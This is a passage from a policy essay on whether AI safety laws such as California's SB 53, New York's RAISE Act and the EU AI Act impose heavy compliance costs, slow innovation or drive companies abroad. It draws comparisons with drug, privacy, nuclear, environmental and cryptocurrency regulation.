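Rinehart concludes that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden, but the evidence is thin. ChatGPT's range starts below the official figure in all three rows, and the models' estimates consistently exceeded California's only for later years. A language model's answer is also another estimate made in advance. It may repeat what companies have written about compliance, and nobody has checked such estimates against a rule whose real cost is known. The vinyl chloride or cotton dust rule would make a good test, provided the outcome was not in the models' training data.

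These totals also depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. California's economists valued the time spent on risk assessments at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. Rinehart notes that outside consultants charge about $148 an hour, which raises the figure to $17,760. The estimated ten-year cost of the rules on automated decisions is $18 billion to $28 billion on the official assumptions, but as much as $210 billion if all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law must comply and pay market rates.

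Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, applied the method to AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems in fields such as hiring, housing and credit. The estimates from four models ranged from $620,000 over ten years for a company that uses such a system to $8.3 million for a company that builds one, and most were between $2 million and $6 million. The totals for the whole economy could reach trillions of dollars even if only 5 percent of businesses had to comply, but Rinehart says they are sure to be higher than the actual impact.

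He had also tried the method on New York's RAISE Act in June 2025. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year, roughly one full-time employee, and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The act was amended after that estimate.

The figure is still useful for scale. At $250 an hour, the highest blended rate that any of the models used for AB 1018, 2,810 hours cost about $700,000. That is 0.14 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An opponent could reply that hours of paperwork are the wrong measure. Researchers at the free-market Mercatus Center argue that people understate regulatory costs when they treat them as mainly clerical, and the estimate leaves out the cost of a delayed release or a lawsuit. But an opponent who makes this reply can no longer claim that the paperwork itself is a heavy burden on the companies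 these laws cover.

### What a patchwork would add

The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much compliance work a company can reuse from one state to the next. Suppose complying with one state's law costs $700,000. If none of the work carries over, ten states cost $7 million. If 80 percent carries over, each additional state adds $140,000, and ten states cost about $2 million. People who warn of 50 competing regimes tend to assume that nothing carries over, while those who dismiss the worry tend to assume that most of the work does. Rinehart's figures don't show how much carries over, because he priced each law separately.

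The evidence so far suggests that frontier developers can reuse much of their compliance work across states. The New York and Illinois laws share so much with SB 53 that one safety framework should largely serve for all three, though Illinois also requires an independent audit. Even on the extreme assumption that all 50 states pass laws as costly as the highest RAISE estimate and no work carries over, the total cost would be about $35 million a year, or 7 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. That would hurt, but it is far from the current situation of three overlapping laws.

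The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on particular uses of AI, because these can apply to banks, landlords and schools, most of which have no compliance staff to share the work. Rinehart notes that Colorado's AI law and a proposal in Connecticut contain requirements like those in California's privacy rules. If the laws define terms differently, a business could have to assess the same hiring software several times, and each assessment would take a larger share of its budget than a safety framework takes of OpenAI's.

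The record of older regulations suggests where cost forecasts for AI laws might go wrong. Disclosure rules require staff time more than new equipment, so an invention like the one that transformed PVC production is less likely to reduce their cost, although AI tools may make the paperwork cheaper. Lawmakers have weakened several bills after opponents estimated their costs, and such changes are one of the most common reasons forecasts turn out too high. A requirement to prove that a model is safe could cost more than predicted. Like the biofuel rule, it would depend on methods that do not fully exist, and its cost would depend on how quickly someone developed them.

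## Does safety regulation slow innovation?

When opponents say that a rule will stifle innovation, they have in mind the products that companies will never develop, which most studies of compliance costs leave out. They could mean that companies will launch fewer new products, different ones, or the same ones later. The distinction matters because a rule can change what companies invent without reducing how much they invent, and a delay can do harm even if every product is eventually launched.

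### Drugs after 1962

The best-known evidence that a safety law reduced innovation comes from American medicine. Before 1962, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to block it. In 1962, after the thalidomide scandal, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked as claimed, gave the FDA power over clinical testing, and removed the deadline.

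In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman measured the effect by counting new chemical entities, which are drugs made from a single formula that nobody had sold before. He found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he built a model of the market. In the model, companies want more formulas on sale when prescriptions and spending on doctors grow, and each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between the number they have and the number they want. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, where it explained 80 percent of the variation. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire fall to the amendments.

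Fifteen years of data are not much to base an eight-year projection on, and introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. Peltzman's comparison with Britain does not depend on the model. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, a relative fall of 54 percent. His model implies a fall of 66 percent for the later period. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the damage, because British firms also sold in America and would drop drugs that could not repay the cost of American approval. The evidence that fewer drugs appeared is strong.

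The effect on patients is harder to establish, because a law meant to keep useless drugs off the market should reduce the number of new drugs. Peltzman argued that the lost drugs were about as good as the ones that still reached the market, and that the amendments hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, put the net cost in sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

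Peltzman inferred a drug's value largely from how much of it people bought. Sales are a questionable measure here, since Congress acted in the belief that advertising was misleading doctors. He repeated the calculation with expert ratings of drugs and reached the same conclusion. But his article did not count any benefit from safer drugs, which he treated separately in a book.

Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek* in 1973, and Senator Gaylord Nelson answered him. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to such evaluations. Other economists proposed different explanations for the decline, including that companies had already made the easier discoveries. Later comparisons found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though by less than in the United States. That suggests the amendments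 caused a large part of the fall but probably not all of it.

The amendments also delayed drugs. William Wardell, the physician whose British data Peltzman used, documented a "drug lag": American patients waited longer than British ones for the same medicine. How long patients wait depends partly on how the agency runs its reviews. *Peltzman Revisited*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, for which companies still had to run large trials.

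### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, is the closest well-studied precedent for a broad European rule on software. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Companies need a legal basis for each use of personal data and must be able to show that they comply. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after enforcement of the GDPR began in May 2018. If both regions would otherwise have moved in parallel, any gap that opened afterwards is the effect of the law. According to INFORMS's summary of the published results, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), EU ventures had 26.1 percent fewer deals a month than expected from the American comparison.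 The gap was about 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3 percent for those less than three years old. A comparison with countries outside both regions gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) report in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* that first funding rounds fell by 17.8 percent. Deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for deals with investors from the venture's own country. They suspect that distant investors found it harder to judge how strictly national authorities would enforce the law. They also caution that the results are difficult to apply to other places and laws.

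"Fewer deals" here means fewer than there would have been without the GDPR. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review by Martin and von Grafenstein, notes that European venture investment kept growing until 2021. Deals are also an input to innovation, so a fall in deals does not show how many products Europe lost.

The most alarming estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR enforcement began, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have succeeded. The paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they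 got from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it was also removing copycat apps and apps without privacy policies. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, and Europe provided less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue.

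The reply badly weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's purge did not affect. They also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app they had already developed. But the law covered any app with European users, so they could find hardly any unaffected apps to compare against, and a slowdown across the whole app business would look the same in their data.

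Evidence from German companies suggests that the GDPR changed what they invented more than how much. Martin and von Grafenstein report on studies that used a national innovation survey and found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. Sales of products new to the whole market fell by 0.9 percent, while sales of products new only to the company rose by 1.8 percent. European companies made a similarly small shift in AI, filing 1.6 percent more patents for methods that need little data and 1.5 percent fewer for methods that need a lot.

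Companies themselves report much more harm. Each year since 2020, at least 56 percent of companies surveyed by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, have said that the GDPR made innovation projects fail or kept them from starting. Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the law has had a significant negative effect overall, although most of the measured effects are small and most of the data end by 2021. Their conclusion is more credible because they had expected modest effects at most.

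### Firms that stay small

Some rules discourage innovation by making it costly for companies to grow. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, fund it with at least 0.3 percent of their payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found unusually many companies just below 50 employees, and a sharp drop in the share of those companies that innovate.

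Companies just under the 50-employee line might differ from others in ways unrelated to the law, so the economists also looked at what happened when demand for a company's exports suddenly rose. Companies normally innovate more after such a rise, but those just under the line responded much less, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules. Aghion and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits, reduce total innovation by 5.7 percent, and lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

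The loss was confined to incremental patents, because a company that has to cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to help it grow far beyond 50 employees. In Germany under the GDPR, by contrast, companies moved from radical to incremental products, because new uses of personal data carried the most legal uncertainty. Regulation therefore does not consistently discourage radical innovation.

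### Nuclear power

People often cite nuclear power in the United States as an industry that regulation made too expensive to survive. Construction costs rose steeply during the 1970s and 1980s as the government added safety requirements, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It added some of these while plants were under construction. Regulators also require companies to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard with no fixed stopping point.

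Engineers have traced only part of the increase in nuclear construction costs to safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explain only part of that. Poor management and falling productivity also contributed, but their effects are hard to separate from those of regulation because extra inspections and redesigns can cause both problems.

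Nuclear construction costs rose much less in several other countries than in the United States. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs fell in South Korea, which built similar plants repeatedly. South Korea regulated its plants too, so safety regulation alone does not make nuclear power unaffordable. The American case is better evidence against changing the rules during an expensive project.

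### Rules that redirected invention

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules can push companies to find better processes and become more competitive, a claim now called the Porter hypothesis. Economists separate a weak version, that rules stimulate some kind of innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation more than repays the cost of complying. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a review by Ambec, Cohen, Elgie and Lanoie, found fairly clear evidence for the weak version and mixed evidence for the strong one.

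The vinyl chloride rule is an example of the strong version, since the process manufacturers adopted to cut workers' exposure also improved production. But a new patent for pollution equipment is weak evidence that a rule helped innovation, because the engineers might otherwise have invented something more valuable.

The GDPR raises the same difficulty. Martin and von Grafenstein describe research finding that large American financial companies with more European business later invested more in AI. Complying had forced them to organize their data, which companies tend to postpone. But the research covered only eleven companies, all rich and able to use American data under looser rules. The GDPR also created a market for privacy software, which American firms came to dominate.

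The strongest case of a rule redirecting invention is the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosols and cleaned circuit boards. DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its research into substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as governments negotiated limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a timetable for cutting production. Within a few years, chemical companies were selling replacement refrigerants, and electronics companies had switched to other solvents or redesigned their soldering so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

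Nobody would have paid much for a substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal, so the Montreal Protocol created the demand. But hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

### The Red Flag laws

Opponents of technology regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. The Act also limited speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines of up to 14 tons, which frightened horses and had killed people, but the railway and horse-carriage trades also lobbied for strict limits. The same rules applied to light motor cars when they appeared, until Parliament repealed them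 for light vehicles in 1896 and allowed those vehicles to travel at 14 miles an hour.

The law can have held back British petrol cars by about ten years at most, because the first practical petrol cars appeared in Germany in 1885 and 1886. Critics then and since have said it set Britain back three decades and lost the country its early lead in cars. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878, though someone still had to walk ahead and the speed limits stayed. The law may have held back light steam carriages for longer, but nobody knows how well those would have sold.

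Historians also give other reasons for Britain's slow start and later weakness. In 1962 the economic historian S. B. Saul emphasised that British engineers preferred refining a car's design to finding cheap ways to make it. America's huge lead came from mass production, which developed after Britain had repealed its law. By 1913 Britain was making more motor vehicles than Germany, which had never had such a rule. The Red Flag laws are therefore good evidence that a rule can delay a product, but not that it can permanently ruin a country's industry.

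### What the harmful rules had in common

The rules that reduced innovation most were those that required companies to get approval before selling, set an open-ended standard, or applied to nearly everyone in an industry. The table compares them with the AI laws.

| Rule | Approval before sale | Standard | Who must comply | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug amendments | Yes | Open-ended, with no deadline for the agency | Makers of every new drug | Over half of new drugs lost; longer waits |
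| American nuclear rules | Yes | Open-ended and changing | Every plant | Higher costs and delays, partly from other causes |
| GDPR | No | Broad principles | Almost any company with Europeans' data | Fewer deals; modest shift to safer products |
| French labour rules | No | Fixed duties | Companies with 50 or more employees | About 6 percent less |
| Montreal Protocol | No | Fixed timetable, free choice of method | Makers and users of listed chemicals | New substitutes |
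| Red Flag laws | No | Fixed method | Every self-propelled road vehicle | Delay of up to about ten years for petrol cars |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Mostly the company's own published framework | Mainly the largest frontier developers | Unknown |
| EU AI Act | For some high-risk uses, often by self-assessment | Broad duties, with a code of practice for large models | Many businesses, plus developers of general-purpose models | Early and mixed |

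Six older rules are too few to show how much each feature matters, and the features tend to occur together, but there are good reasons to expect them to matter. A company waiting for approval earns nothing from its product. An open-ended standard makes it hard to know when the work is finished, and Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR's flexible principles caused paralysis more often than flexibility. A fixed standard avoids that problem but can still be restrictive if it dictates a method, as the Red Flag laws did by requiring vehicles to travel at walking pace behind a man on foot. The Montreal Protocol set a target and let engineers choose how to reach it.

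SB 53, a disclosure law, is fairly mild in all three respects. The RAISE Act is similar, but developers know less about their future duties because the state can add rules. Herbosch argues in the law review article *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that narrow duties of this kind, such as documentation and clear accountability, can make AI safer without slowing innovation much. The argument is legal and includes no measurements, but the older cases are consistent with it.

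Developers can still be tempted to stay below a threshold, as French companies do. That temptation is probably weak for frontier AI, because even Rinehart's highest estimate of the cost of complying with the original RAISE Act is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

SB 1047 would have been riskier for innovation than SB 53 because its ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk" was an open-ended standard that the state could enforce in court. Amodei's 2026 proposal to let the government block releases would be even closer to the drug amendments. Peltzman's evidence is more relevant to that proposal than to any American AI law now in force. For supporters of such a power, the main lessons of the drug case are to set the agency a deadline and define what counts as passing.

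The EU AI Act resembles the GDPR in its breadth and use of general principles, and the GDPR's record suggests that such a law causes modest losses across many companies, with most of the loss falling on young ones. The Act's duties for the largest models are narrower, and the code of practice removes some of the uncertainty.

### What AI progress shows so far

The leading AI models improved faster than expected in 2026, which is evidence against the claim that SB 53 badly slowed American AI. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic is among the developers that SB 53 regulates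 most heavily.

This is fairly good evidence against a large effect. A slowdown as large as the one after the drug amendments, about 60 percent, would have cut the yearly gain from 14 points to between five and six. The evidence cannot rule out a small effect. The French figure, a 5.7 percent loss, would lower the gain by less than one point a year, far less than the gap between one record model and the next.

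The index also cannot show what would have happened without the law. Spending on computing power grew enormously over the same period, which could hide a slowdown caused by the law. Every leading American developer does business in California, so there is no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. Chinese developers are a poor substitute because export controls limit their access to chips. The index measures how capable the best models are, so it would miss a small company that gave up on a product or a developer that released fewer models for free.

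Because the large developers already published safety frameworks, SB 53 also had little room to change how fast they worked.

### First studies of the EU AI Act

Early research on the AI Act has mostly looked at what happened after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. One comparison of more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023 found a clear decline in the number formed in the EU relative to the United States after the proposal. Companies could have been reacting to the prospect of regulation, although the proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The United States could also have pulled ahead because that release set off an investment boom centred on American companies.

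A study of AI in healthcare examined medical device approvals, patents and venture funding over six years. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the EU AI Act was announced, apart from a difference in averages in one data source. Medical devices already had to meet strict rules before sale, so the Act may have added less there than it would in other fields. Another comparison, covering the GDPR, Europe's climate laws and the AI Act together, attributed only about 2 percent of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States to stricter regulation, and the rest to Europe's mix of industries and other structural differences.

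Investors did not treat the EU's April 2021 proposal as bad news for every company. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund study of share prices around the announcement, found higher returns for companies that had a larger presence in the EU and were also hiring faster in AI. The study attributes this to their experience with European regulators, which helps them cope with new rules. Even if these companies gain an advantage over rivals, there could still be less innovation overall.

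Companies' reports of their own experience are more negative. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which one-third of developers at small European technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent had not. They mostly blamed data handling and safety checks, and the GDPR may be responsible for much of the data-handling burden. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop, found significant practical hurdles even before the first provisions had taken full effect.

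Better estimates will take time because the law keeps changing. The Act was due to apply in full on August 2, 2026, but the EU's institutions agreed on May 7 to amend it, and member states' governments approved the change on June 29, according to Paal's *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen* (2026). A start-up founder deciding in early 2026 whether to build a product for the European market could not be sure which rules would apply.

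## Do companies, investment and technical leadership go elsewhere?

A rule that discourages a product in one place may only send it somewhere else. A company can move its laboratory, make its next investment abroad, or stay where it is and stop serving customers where the rule applies. If a laboratory moves, the place loses jobs and tax revenue, but residents can usually still buy the product. Residents do lose the product if a company withdraws its service, though the company may never have employed anyone there.

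### Polluting factories

Economists have studied regulatory flight longest in manufacturing. The "pollution haven hypothesis" predicts that strict environmental rules push polluting industries towards places with lax ones. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the evidence from two decades of American rules and called the evidence of flight to developing countries "weak, at best". Between 1973 and 1985, the chemical and mineral industries' share of American manufacturers' investment abroad rose only from 25.7 to 26.5 percent, and the share of the chemical industry's foreign investment that went to developing countries fell.

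Jaffe and colleagues gave several reasons. Complying with federal environmental rules made up about 2 percent of American industry's total production costs on average, so wages, energy and raw materials mattered more. Other rich countries had similar rules. Companies also rarely move existing factories, though they can choose a different site for the next one. Large companies in the most polluting industries did take state rules into account when they opened new branch plants.

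*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) drew on twenty more years of research and better data. It found that pollution havens exist, but that the effects are mostly small and concentrated in a few industries. In one study of 42 countries, a 10 percent wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2 percent. The effect was larger for American multinationals in counties with strict air pollution rules, which responded by producing 9 percent more abroad and expanding their assets there by 5.3 percent.

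The largest effects appear over short distances. Within New York State, counties under strict air pollution rules attracted nearly 63 percent fewer relocating plants than other counties, whereas most comparisons between states found little or no effect. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that the rules matter more between nearby places because those places differ less in other ways. By the same reasoning, a state AI law should drive out a company most easily when another state offers nearly the same workers, investors and customers.

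Nobody has a good measure of how strict a country's rules are, which is a persistent weakness of this research. An analysis of eleven studies of new plants found that the results depended heavily on the method and data.

### Cryptocurrency in New York

In 2015 New York began requiring a "BitLicense" from companies that hold or exchange digital currency for customers. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Coinsetter spent nearly $50,000 on its application and a competitor reported spending about $100,000. Roberts (2015), in *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York*, listed ten companies that left when the deadline to apply passed in August. A few had offices in the state and moved them, while others cut off New York customers. Kraken, a San Francisco exchange that cut off its New York customers, said compliance would cost more than the New York market was worth.

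Most of the best-funded companies stayed in New York, and 22 applied for a licence, but approval was slow. *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* (Wieczner, 2018) reported that New York had granted only five licences by May 2018. Japan had issued 16 within nine months of starting its own scheme. The general counsel of Coinsource, which runs Bitcoin cash machines, thought none of New York's requirements were unreasonable, but said "it can't be a three-year process". Meanwhile, New Yorkers went without services that people in other states could use.

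Opponents of the licence were therefore right that companies would leave, but investment did not leave with them. *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024) matched crypto companies based in New York with similar ones in other states. The two groups had raised money at a similar pace before the licence. Two years after it, the New York companies had raised on average 1.4 times as much as the others.

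The paper's explanation is that the licence forced companies to disclose more, which helped investors tell sound companies from frauds. This fits the detailed results, in which start-ups gained most, and foreign investors and those new to crypto put in more money. The economists found no gain when they ran the same test on California, which had no such licence.

The average gain is less certain than the gain for start-ups, because it is no longer statistically significant once the economists control for factors such as company age and type of funding deal. The study also sorted companies by where they were headquartered. Kraken's withdrawal left New York customers without a service, but it could not show up as a loss in New York's funding because the company was based elsewhere.

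New York remained attractive to the crypto industry for years. Fortune (2022) reported that companies there raised $4.74 billion in crypto venture funding in 2021, more than in any other American area, excluding one $3.4 billion deal in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Plant biotechnology and stem cells

BASF, the German chemical company, announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant science division from Limburgerhof to Raleigh, North Carolina. It had spent 13 years getting European approval for Amflora, a potato genetically modified to produce industrial starch. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that the German unit would lose about 140 jobs, many of which would move to the United States or to BASF's other sites in Berlin and Belgium.

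BASF's move to North Carolina is the clearest case here of a laboratory leaving because of conditions in its home market, but the rules were only part of the cause. A BASF board member blamed a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians". ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) reported that the division's president, Peter Eckes, cited both regulation and the "socio-political climate", and said the company was not leaving Europe completely. A looser law would not have persuaded shoppers to buy the crops, and Europe's rules would still have applied to any seed BASF sold there from North Carolina. The company gave up selling the crops in Europe and moved its researchers to the US, where farmers were buying such crops.

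In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. The research remained legal, and the limit did not apply to private or state money. American output then ran 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, according to a research summary by the technology think tank ITIF (2012).

The gap later narrowed. Furman, Murray and Stern found in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that elite American institutions and American scientists with partners abroad drove the research after 2003. Well-connected scientists found other money or worked with colleagues in countries without the limit. In 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research, so the federal restriction also helped one state attract scientists from others.

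### What makes leaving easy

The cases differ in what a company or scientist would have had to abandon and in whether moving would have escaped the rule.

| Case | What held people in place | Could moving escape the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental rules | Factories already built | Yes, if the goods could still be imported | Small shifts, mainly in new plants |
| BitLicense | New York's investors and banks | Only by giving up New York customers | Some exchanges withdrew; funding for local start-ups grew |
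| BASF's crops | Laboratories and existing staff | Not for sales in Europe | Headquarters moved; European products cancelled |
| Stem-cell funding | University posts and colleagues | Yes, with private, state or foreign money | Output fell, then partly recovered |
| SB 53 | Engineers and investors around San Francisco | Probably not, while selling to Californians | OpenAI and Anthropic stayed |

A frontier developer has very few fixed assets in California. It delivers its product over the internet, and its chips sit in data centres that it can build or rent wherever electricity is cheap, so its equipment is easier to move than a steelworks' equipment. Its researchers are harder to move than a steelworks' staff, because they can change employers in San Francisco without moving house.

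Moving its head office would also do little to free a company from SB 53. The law covers developers based on computing power and revenue, not location, so a company that moved to Texas and kept its Californian users would probably have the same duties. A developer would have more reason to withhold a product from California than to move, but few would give up so many customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

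### The predicted flight from California

In a letter to Senator Wiener on August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) warned that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It quoted Representative Lofgren's fear that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Withholding models is a more serious threat than incorporating elsewhere, which is a weak one because OpenAI and Anthropic were already Delaware corporations while working in San Francisco.

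Chamber of Progress predicted that technology companies would flee and take "their tax revenue with them". It called the threat of perjury charges "a surefire way" to drive developers out, but that August legislators removed the sworn certificate that carried this threat. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that Wiener dismissed the forecasts as a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians.

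OpenAI used the prediction to argue for federal regulation. A federal law would remove companies' reason to move to another state, but not their reason to move abroad. The prediction is therefore a better argument for preemption than for having no rules.

SB 1047 never took effect, but SB 53 partly tests the broader claim that California's AI rules drive companies away, and so far the evidence is against it. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed the law, OpenAI promised California's attorney general that it would stay in the state. OpenAI was under pressure to settle his review of its corporate restructuring, but a company that found SB 53 intolerable would have been reluctant to agree. AI companies also led the recovery of San Francisco's office market in 2025, while legislators were debating the bill.

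Investors have not avoided the developers that SB 53 covers either. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The sale is strong evidence that investors are not generally abandoning regulated developers, but weak evidence about small companies or about what investors would have paid without the law.

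Much of the movement so far has had other causes. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, blaming a law on what schools tell parents about pupils' gender identity. A month later he backed SB 1047. Developers put their largest data centres in states such as Texas and Tennessee mainly because they need land and a lot of electricity quickly, and they began doing so before SB 53 existed.

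Taxes are harder to separate from SB 53 because of a coincidence of timing. In late 2025 a health workers' union proposed a ballot measure for a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. A count of rich founders who left around that date would mix the effects of the two, even though the tax could cost each billionaire at least $50 million and SB 53 charged them nothing personally. It would be better to compare AI developers that SB 53 covers with wealthy Californians in other industries. If both groups left at similar rates, the AI law was probably not the reason.

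Share prices are even less useful for this purpose. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the sale and were about 45 percent above it by December 4, according to two *Fortune* reports that month. SB 53 was in force throughout, so it can't explain the swings. Claims that the November midterm elections moved technology shares because of AI regulation call for the same caution. Interest rates, earnings, data centre spending and tax proposals also affected those prices at the time, and an index of technology companies includes many that no frontier AI law covers. A convincing test would compare companies covered by a law with similar exempt ones on the day investors learned something new about that law.

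### Products kept out of Europe

Opponents of regulation have the best evidence for one form of exit, withholding products, and nearly all of that evidence comes from Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns. Italy's privacy authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month that spring. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, reached iPhones in the EU about five months after it reached those in the United States.

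In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next open models that could handle images in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was uncertainty about whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU in March 2025, a year and a half after the US launch and with fewer features.

These delays show that large companies do withhold AI products, sometimes for more than a year. But privacy and competition law caused the delays, not the AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models, which began only in August 2025. The cases support the narrower forecast that companies hold a product back when a regulator might block it or demand changes to how they built it. A duty to publish a safety framework creates much less of that uncertainty than a duty to prove that a model's training was lawful.

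So far, no company has carried out a threat to leave Europe altogether. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to go. Meta refused to sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models but kept its services running in Europe. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them well off, and developers would rather comply late than lose that market.

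### Do safety rules hand the lead to China?

The argument about China is that regulation could harm the United States as a whole. A laboratory that California drives to Texas is still in the country, but rules that slow all American developers may let a foreign government gain the most powerful technology of its time. The argument has support in both American parties. In a 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

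Many rules barely burden developers, so the simplest version of the argument, that any rule helps China, is easy to refute. A stronger version is that the American lead is small, rivals will not slow down if American developers do, and a rule can do lasting damage if it slows research itself. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A rule that delays every release by one month cuts the visible lead to five months, where it stays. A rule that slows research by 10 percent shrinks the lead by more than a month every year, and erases it in about five years if Chinese developers keep their pace. The lead would shrink faster still if being ahead in AI lets a developer use its own models to speed up the next round of research.

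The most systematic reply is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty development destroys. He rejects all three assumptions.

His best evidence is that America's lead over China shrank. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote, the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. American developers then had roughly ten times China's computing capacity for AI and almost twelve times its private investment. No American law at the time required frontier developers to test their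 models or limited what they could release, so safety legislation can't have narrowed the gap.

The figures make the two countries look more equal than they were, because by the end of 2024 the best models scored so close to the maximum on MMLU that the test could barely distinguish them. A shrinking gap also supports the opposing argument, since if the lead is only a few months, a modest slowdown is enough to lose it. Abiri can answer that a lead of a few months is not worth much, but that depends on what a country could do with those months, which no benchmark measures.

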